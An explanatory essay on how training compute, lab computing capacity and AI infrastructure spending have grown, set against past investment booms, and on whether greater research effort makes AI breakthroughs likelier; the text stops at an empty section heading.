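# Computing power and funding in AI compared with earlier eras, and the chance of further breakthroughs

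## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. It has been a research field since the 1950s. Most of its leading systems today are large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A few companies and divisions, called frontier labs, train the most capable ones; the best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The computing power used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI. Spending and the number of researchers have also grown.

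Some forecasters argue from this growth to a prediction about discovery. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI now receives far more search effort than at any earlier time. Search effort means everything that goes into finding new methods: researchers, computing power for experiments, and the work of AI systems that assist or replace researchers.
2. More search effort means more attempts at new ideas.
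3. More attempts mean that breakthroughs arrive sooner.
4. Another large jump in capability within a few years is therefore likelier than the past record alone suggests.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the growing number of researchers makes up for, and perhaps outweighs, the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The argument sounds simple partly because words such as "compute" and "breakthrough" have several meanings. It is easier to judge once the reader knows what the researchers and the chips do.

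### How a model is trained

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To make a prediction, the computer combines the input text with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training starts with parameters set at random, so the model's first predictions are useless. The computer takes a batch of text, compares the predictions with the tokens that come next, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss. An optimizer, the rule that turns this information into adjustments, changes all the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats with new text. After many cycles, the model predicts well. Developers then train it further on worked examples, human feedback and problems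 whose answers a computer can check.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The main phase of training takes about six operations per parameter per token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this approximation. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

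That figure covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers train small models to try out ideas, then larger ones to see whether the ideas still work. Research compute is the computing power these experiments use. After release, answering each user's question also takes computation, which engineers call inference. Experiments, final runs and inference all draw on the same stock of chips, and a chip being used for inference cannot run an experiment at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

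Only part of a lab's computing power goes to the search for new methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest also included work other than search, such as generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. The number of chips a lab uses is therefore a poor measure of its search effort, and the size of its biggest training run is a worse one.

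### A better method or more chips

A lab that wants a better model can keep its method and scale it up, with more parameters, more text and hence more compute. Ho and colleagues start from a formula that describes what this buys:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Raising N and D shrinks the last two terms, but each further increase shrinks them by less.

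The other route is algorithmic progress, which means improving methods so that a lab can reach the same result with less compute. Ho and colleagues would rate a method twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute.

One example is the optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. For years the standard choice for large models had been AdamW. Muon handles parameters in whole tables (matrices) rather than one at a time. Each adjustment to a matrix combines many directions of change, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon evens out their strengths so that the model also learns along the weaker directions. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW faded as models grew. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to parameters that kept growing during long runs.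 They added a small, constant pull of every parameter toward zero and rescaled the adjustments to suit matrices of different shapes. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW in their scaling experiments using about 52 percent of the training FLOP.

A lab could get the same result without any new idea by keeping AdamW and using about 1.9 times as much compute (1 divided by 0.52). At fivefold growth a year, the leading labs' training compute rises by that factor in about five months. Muon is real algorithmic progress, and labs have since used it for large models, but a gain of this size is too small to stand out from the general trend.

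"Better" also depends on which resource is held fixed. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small models and finds Muon ahead in every main comparison with equal amounts of data. When compared by training time, AdamW did better for language models, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time in the version tested. The experiments don't show whether this would hold on a large cluster.

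### Breakthroughs and jumps

A breakthrough is a new method that later lifts AI capability well above the earlier trend. The jump is the measured effect of that method, a sudden rise in capability or in its rate of growth. The jump can come years after the discovery or build up gradually as labs apply the method at larger scale.

The transformer, a network design published in 2017, underlies nearly all of today's language models. It displaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, and its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same loss. It needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. The researchers describe such a gain as a function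 of compute, f(C): if the old method needs C operations to reach some result, the new one needs C/f(C). For Muon, f(C) is a little under 2 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. For the transformer, f(C) keeps rising with C, so a team with few chips would have seen only part of the benefit. In terms of the loss formula, this means the transformer changed the exponents and not only the constants.

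AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, offers one convention for deciding how large a rise must be to count as a jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* extrapolates the earlier trend and calculates how many years ahead of schedule the new result came. If a score had been rising by 2 points a year and then gained 30 at once, the advance would be worth about fifteen years of earlier progress, which falls in the group's "moderate" class of 10 to 100 years. AI Impacts acknowledges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that the choice of trend line is partly a matter of judgment. A ten-year threshold is also very demanding in a field that already moves fast.

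A jump in the rate of growth appears on a chart as a steeper line rather than a single leap. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through intermediate steps before answering. Models without that technique gained 6 points a year. Scaling can also bend a curve upward without any new discovery. If a lab suddenly trained a known design with a hundred times more compute, its scores would probably leap.

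### Where the argument could fail

The claim that search effort is at a record fails if the search itself has grown little, even if total spending is at a record. Most of the increase in spending could be going to serving customers and to larger runs of known methods. Dollar figures can also be misleading. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the same money buys fewer operations in experiments.

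More effort need not mean more attempts, either. Rival labs that keep their results secret may each test the same idea. A convincing test may also cost more as models grow, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, as at first seemed possible with Muon. If the cost of a test rises as fast as the budget, the number of tests stays the same. Alexander also writes on Astral Codex Ten that frontier labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If that is right, most of the extra effort refines the present approach, and attempts at something different remain rare in the best-funded labs.

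More attempts bring breakthroughs sooner only if each attempt keeps a reasonable chance of success. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. When each advance takes more effort than the last, economists call this diminishing returns to research. If total effort doubles and the effort needed per breakthrough also doubles, breakthroughs come at the same pace as before. If the effort needed per breakthrough triples, they come more slowly, even with record spending.

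The conclusion about the next few years depends on two further conditions. First, the idea must take effect in time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models a mass product, although Alexander argues that labs spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to do so again. Second, growing effort must make a breakthrough more likely than the past record suggests. But AI's past record comes from decades in which effort was already growing, so a forecaster who takes the historical frequency of breakthroughs and then raises it to account for growing effort may be counting the same growth twice.

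### The level of effort and its growth

Whether that bonus is legitimate depends on the difference between the level of effort and its growth, which the phrase "more effort than ever" blurs. The level is the amount of effort in a given year, measured for example by the number of researchers. The growth is the percentage by which that amount rises from one year to the next. Effort in a field can be at an all-time high even if it has stopped growing.

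Whether a small, growing field should produce more breakthroughs next year than a large, steady one depends on how effort is counted. In this example, the small field has 1,000 researchers, a number that has long risen by 20 percent a year, and the large field has employed 100,000 for ten years. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, the large field should produce more than eighty times as many breakthroughs. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report on when AI might match people at virtually any cognitive task, counts effort proportionally instead. It treats every 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial, meaning one unit of effort that could have produced the result. On that count, the small field gets about 18 trials next year, because its accumulated total grows by 20 percent. The large field adds 100,000 researcher-years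 to a million and gets fewer than 10. Ten years later, with the same staff, it gets about 5 a year.

The case for counting proportionally rests on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a slightly simplified notation it reads:

dT/dt = δ · R · T^φ

T is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the productivity of present research. Dividing both sides by T gives the percentage rate of progress, δR/T^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology advances, so a constant number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. Progress at a steady rate g then requires the number of researchers to grow at the rate (1−φ)g. If φ equals 1, the denominator equals 1 and the rate of progress depends only on R.

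Davidson takes φ to be below 1 because in many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant. Davidson also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in technology has the same chance of achieving the goal. Together, these assumptions imply that steady exponential growth in the number of researchers produces the same number of trials every year, however large the field becomes, and that only faster growth produces more. Doubling the number of researchers overnight still doubles the rate of progress at first, but the gain shrinks as the remaining problems get harder.

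The two ways of counting give different forecasts for AI. If the level of effort matters, today's record level is enough to raise the odds of a breakthrough, and the odds would stay high even if budgets stopped rising tomorrow. If growth matters, the odds are better than in the past only while effort grows faster than it did in the earlier years used for comparison. They would fall back once growth slowed, even with more people and chips at work than ever before.

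## How much computing power AI development uses, and how long its growth can last

Computing power has the longest public record of any part of AI's search effort, so it is a good way to measure that effort's level and growth. Nearly all the figures come from one organization, Epoch AI, which estimates them from published model details, company disclosures and satellite images of data centers. When two of its estimates agree, it is often because they share data.

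### Training runs since the 1950s

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950. Many developers never publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the number of parameters and training tokens, they can assume six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice.

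*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history of training compute into three eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computers were improving. After 2010, as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) spread, the doubling time fell to about six months. The third era began in late 2015, when large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times the usual amount of compute. Training AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's data. That was 190 times as much as for ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Microsoft published in December 2015.

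Later estimates put growth since 2010 at between four and five times a year. Epoch AI gives 4.4 for notable models, although its regression on 428 of them yields 4.7, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 4.1. Over fifteen years, growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies compute more than a billionfold, and growth of 4.7 times a year produces almost eight times that amount.

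Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds signs that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about fourfold a year. Training compute for notable language models as a group grew as much as ninefold a year between 2017 and 2024, partly because they started far below the largest game-playing programs.

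| Model | Published | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | University of Toronto | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
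| Grok 3 | February 2025 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 740 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the top of the table, persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the exception because it came from a modest training run. Google trained the first one with less than half a percent of the compute that AlphaGo Lee had used the year before. Record-setting runs used the design later.

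Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Labs have probably gone further since. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Anthropic's model Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation starts from 300 megawatts of electricity, enough for 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could perform 4 × 10²⁰ per second in total. Three months at 40 percent of that speed comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses the same total. The number of chips, the duration and the 40 percent are all assumptions, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than a lab's own disclosure would be.

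If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the record in December 2026 would be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Secrecy explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that labs may also have chosen smaller runs and used the compute for experiments first. Grok 4 shows the risk of skipping those experiments, since it was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the fivefold trend has held since mid-2025.

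### What the growth consists of

Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 1.8 of those doublings. The remaining half doubling has to come from cheaper computing. This is consistent with a separate figure for chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, or slightly more than half a doubling. That improvement comes in bursts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

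More than three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore comes from rising spending, so most of the growth would stop if budgets stopped rising. In the decades before 2010, by contrast, compute grew at about the pace of hardware improvement.

In physical terms, this growth comes from longer training runs, more chips and faster chips. Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of AI chips, became 2.5 times as powerful each year. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an account of that study in the newsletter Superintelligence, puts growth in the number of chips at 1.6-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for the speed of each chip.

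Run length growing 1.4-fold a year and cluster performance growing 2.5-fold would together raise training compute only 3.5-fold a year, well short of the fivefold growth observed. The figures cover different periods and different sets of machines, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Labs may also have used a larger share of each cluster for single runs, or spread runs over several clusters. The differences in coverage also make the contribution of longer runs uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, but growth of 1.4-fold a year accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings in a fivefold trend.

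### How much capacity exists

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers measure the total computing power of a lab or the world in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise, for training and inference. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

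By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, because new chips take time to install. Capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total sold would pass 50 million around the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

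Worldwide growth in AI computing power is slower than it was just after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest in September 2024 had about 100,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for three months at 40 percent of its top speed, the run would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some eighteen times as much as Grok 4's training. The hardware for a much larger run therefore already exists, but SpaceXAI is unlikely to devote the whole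 site to one model soon, because it shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

Epoch AI estimates that five frontier labs had the following capacity in December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
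| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity year by year. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. This electrical capacity roughly tripled each year. Computing power rose even faster, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025, the computing power available for research and development grew less than the total because OpenAI devoted a smaller share to it than in 2024.

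### From gigawatts to chips

A chip needs a predictable amount of electricity, so a data center's power capacity indicates how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's published power capacity into a number of chips. The researchers think it 90 percent likely that the published figure covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other building loads, they first divide it by between 1.1 and 1.7.

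They then work out which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware, so they assume that the mix of chips it added resembles the mix Nvidia sold a few months earlier. If half the chips sold were a model that needs 1,500 watts and half a model that needs 1,000, they would assign 60 percent of the new power to the first model and 40 percent to the second. They divide each model's share of the power by its watts per chip to get the number of chips, then convert that number to H100-equivalents.

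The computing power a megawatt supplies depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs nearly 690 of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. The median of 1.74 million is based on a mixture.

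Spending data provide a partly independent check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its year-end rate of spending by the going hourly price of a chip gives about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's computing power could therefore have grown closer to threefold than fourfold in 2025.

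The evidence for Anthropic's computing power is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon designed.

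Even an accurate count of H100-equivalents can understate growth in useful capacity, because the unit reflects a chip's theoretical top speed. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data never reaches that speed, so better memory, networking or software can raise useful capacity without changing the count. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold.

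### The limit on longer runs

Longer training runs cannot keep contributing to growth indefinitely. A lab commits to the methods and chips available when it starts a run, and it could use better ones if it waited. Beyond a certain run length, a lab does better by starting later and training for less time.

A simple model shows where that point lies. Suppose a lab must finish on a fixed date and can choose only when to start. A run of L years performs an amount of computation proportional to L, but it uses methods and chips that are L years old by the end. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

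L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithmic progress to be threefold a year and the improvement in hardware price-performance to be 1.35-fold. The combined rate is 4.05-fold a year, which makes g about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4.05). The best length is then 1/1.4 of a year, or about 8.6 months.

An eighteen-month run that finished on the same day as the ideal one would achieve about 30 percent less. A six-month run would achieve 94 percent as much as the ideal one, so labs gain little by extending a run from six months to the ideal length. Faster progress shortens the ideal length. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the ideal run would last less than six months, and if they improved only twofold, about a year. Epoch AI's own interval for the ideal length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

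At the present trend, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some labs may have reached it already. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will lose a yearly growth factor of 1.4, which would cut its growth from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year if nothing else changed. Labs could make up the difference by adding chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by linking several sites for one run. Epoch AI also thinks labs can add new chips in the middle of a run, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation.

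### The limit on a growing share

Whether labs can add chips faster than before depends on where the chips come from. Leading labs have so far grown faster than world capacity because much of that capacity was used for other things. The five median estimates for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38 and 51 percent of the world capacity in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had between 18 and 24 percent. The rest of the world's chips probably served smaller developers, openly available models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

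Epoch AI works through an example in which two labs together have 20 percent of world compute. Their capacity grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, and the world's grows threefold. After t years, their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

Under this formula, the labs' share of world production rises by a third each year, to about 27 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 47 percent after three. It doubles in roughly two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. The formula gives more than 100 percent before the end of the sixth year, so before then the labs' growth must slow or world production must grow faster.

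The timing depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the labs' computing power keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows only 2.6-fold, the labs' share doubles in about a year and seven months and reaches 80 percent in a little over three years. If the labs' growth slows to 3.5-fold a year while the world's is threefold, their share reaches 80 percent in about nine years.

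Recent spending suggests that the leading labs are still increasing their share of computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their capacity may be growing more slowly than their spending, because they have to pay more to take chips away from other users. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these two labs are the most likely cause. Long contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity. In one case, Anthropic got around this by renting all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

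### What would slow and what would not

Once the labs can no longer take chips from other users, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such increases are feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

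Money alone would not remove the delay, because larger expansions require things that take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a lab can rent a small number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands within about six months. A very large data center takes a year or more, and a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds roughly a year to the wait. At mid-2025 growth rates, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

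OpenAI's budget does not yet show the slowdown. The forecast started from growth in compute spending of about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI also judges, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier labs. The argument about lead times may still be right for the next tenfold increase, which would depend more on new power plants and chip factories.

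Growth in a lab's total computing capacity would slow before growth in its largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving final runs a larger fraction of their chips. If labs took those chips from experiments rather than inference, training compute would keep growing steadily while the search for new methods shrank.

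Total computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped rising. If the world's stock of chips had just tripled in a year and spending then stayed flat, each year's budget would still buy about 49 percent more computing power than the last, at the recent rate of improvement. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would double in the first year and grow by about 74 percent in the second. Growth would then slow toward 49 percent a year. Labs could also keep developing new methods and training new models on the chips they already had.

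## AI spending compared with past scientific programmes and investment booms

AI companies and their suppliers now spend close to $1 trillion a year on chips, data centers and power supply. Most of this money buys equipment that will serve customers, much as railway money bought track, so the right comparison is an earlier construction boom. Comparing the whole sum with the Apollo programme makes AI look like the largest research project in history. Apollo and the Manhattan Project should instead be compared with the much smaller amount that frontier labs spend on research.

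### Data centers beside canals, railways and telecoms

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a September paper for the Brookings Institution, compares AI with earlier American booms. Its calculation starts with the cost of a single 200-megawatt campus for training AI. The campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on the power connection.

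In the paper's central case, developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States from 2025 through 2032, nearly a hundred times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At 2025 costs, that would take $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that costs rise 4 percent a year and adds the early spending on about 117 gigawatts more that would open after 2032. This brings the total to $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.63 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). The estimate leaves out 227 gigawatts of planned capacity that he assumes developers would never complete, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

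In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, 许 translated an interview in which Van Nieuwerburgh gave averages for five earlier booms. Several differ from the averages in Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft. The table shows both sets. The last column gives rough figures, calculated by multiplying the shares by the size of the economy at the time. The data on the size of the economy come from official US statistics and, for the years before 1929, from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates.

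| Boom | Average share of US GDP, September 2026 | Average share of US GDP, March 2026 draft | Approximate total in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals (about 1815–1845) | 0.66% | – | $10 billion |
| Railways (1870–1890; draft 1865–1890) | 2.24% | 2.4% | $160 billion |
| Electrification (1905–1925) | 0.5% | 1.1% | $120–270 billion |
| Highways (1950s; draft 1956–1973) | 1.1% | 1.6% | $1.1–1.6 trillion, 1956–1973 |
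| Telecoms and fiber (1996–2003) | 1.10% | 0.8% | $1.1–1.5 trillion |
| AI, projected (2025–2032) | 3.63% | 2.8% | $9 trillion |

The AI projection ranks first both as a share of GDP and in dollars, but the order below it changes. Railways come second as a share of GDP but far behind highways and telecoms in dollars, because the American economy of the 1870s was much smaller than it is today. Electrification is ahead of telecoms in the March draft but well behind in the September version. Both versions use the same dates for telecoms, so the change in the telecoms figure must come from what Van Nieuwerburgh counted.

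Estimates of a boom's size depend at least as much on which spending is counted as on which dates are chosen. The Federal Highway Administration's final cost estimate for the interstate highways was $129 billion over 35 years, less than 0.2 percent of GDP in that period. A figure of 1.1 or 1.6 percent of GDP must therefore include a lot of ordinary road building as well.

The railway figure, by contrast, excludes locomotives and other rolling stock, as Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges, while the AI figure includes the comparable equipment, chips. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data-centre campus. Without it, the projection for buildings and power is about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railway average. In some peak years, railway investment also exceeded 4 percent of GDP, more than AI's projected average.

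Economic growth is a much smaller source of uncertainty in the projection than the number of gigawatts. If GDP grew 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, AI's share would be about 3.5 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that even a productivity boom, with real growth of 4 percent, would lower it only to about 3 percent.

### What companies have already spent

Most of the $10.3 trillion is a forecast. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which build much of the world's AI capacity, increased their combined capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026.

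The 2025 amount equals about 1.3 percent of US GDP, slightly above the telecoms average and well below the railway average. If the 2026 projection holds, this year's share will be about 2.5 percent, above the railway average but below the railway peak. These comparisons are rough because the five companies' spending includes construction abroad and things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes other developers' data centers.

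Spending would have to keep rising to reach $10.3 trillion. If the five companies' budgets are taken as the national total for 2025 and 2026, spending would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year over the remaining six years. Worldwide forecasts for 2027 are already near that level. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research company TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

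### How much of a lab's money pays for research

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so their yearly compute bills measure their use of computing power more directly than capital expenditure does. The clearest breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, lists $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of that research compute over several years, which is probably why Epoch AI's total for research and development is higher, at about $5 billion.

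Roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, a quarter to serving users and 7 percent to final training runs. Final runs therefore made up about a tenth of its research and development compute spending. They are also a small part of research and development at the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, although both spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that a frontier lab has to pay for more experiments because it doesn't yet know which ideas will work, while a lab that is catching up has fewer directions to explore.

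The share of OpenAI's spending that goes to research has since fallen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, out of a total of about $16 billion. If half of the $50 billion planned for 2026 still goes to research and development, that would be $25 billion, five times the 2024 figure.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports, based on the company's securities filing, that compute costs equalled 58 percent of that quarter's revenue.

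It is harder to tell how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives figures from that report for one week in July. Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute, and research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. Both figures are shares of research and development compute, so they don't show how much compute goes to research compared with serving customers.

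A rough total for the five largest labs is still possible:

1. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first three quarters of 2026 and will probably reach $30 billion for the year. With OpenAI's planned $50 billion, that makes $80 billion.
2. The two labs had just under half of the five labs' computing capacity at the end of 2025. If spending follows capacity, all five will spend about $170 billion.
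3. If research and development takes between 40 and 60 percent, as at OpenAI in 2025, its share is roughly $70 billion to $100 billion.
4. Taking off a tenth for final runs leaves $60 billion to $90 billion.

The second step is the weakest, because Google and Meta own most of their chips and pay less for them than a company renting them would. The result also includes some development work that isn't search, and it leaves out researchers' salaries. Even so, it suggests that the compute used for search costs less than a tenth of what the industry spends on chips and buildings in a year.

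### Research budgets beside Apollo and the Manhattan Project

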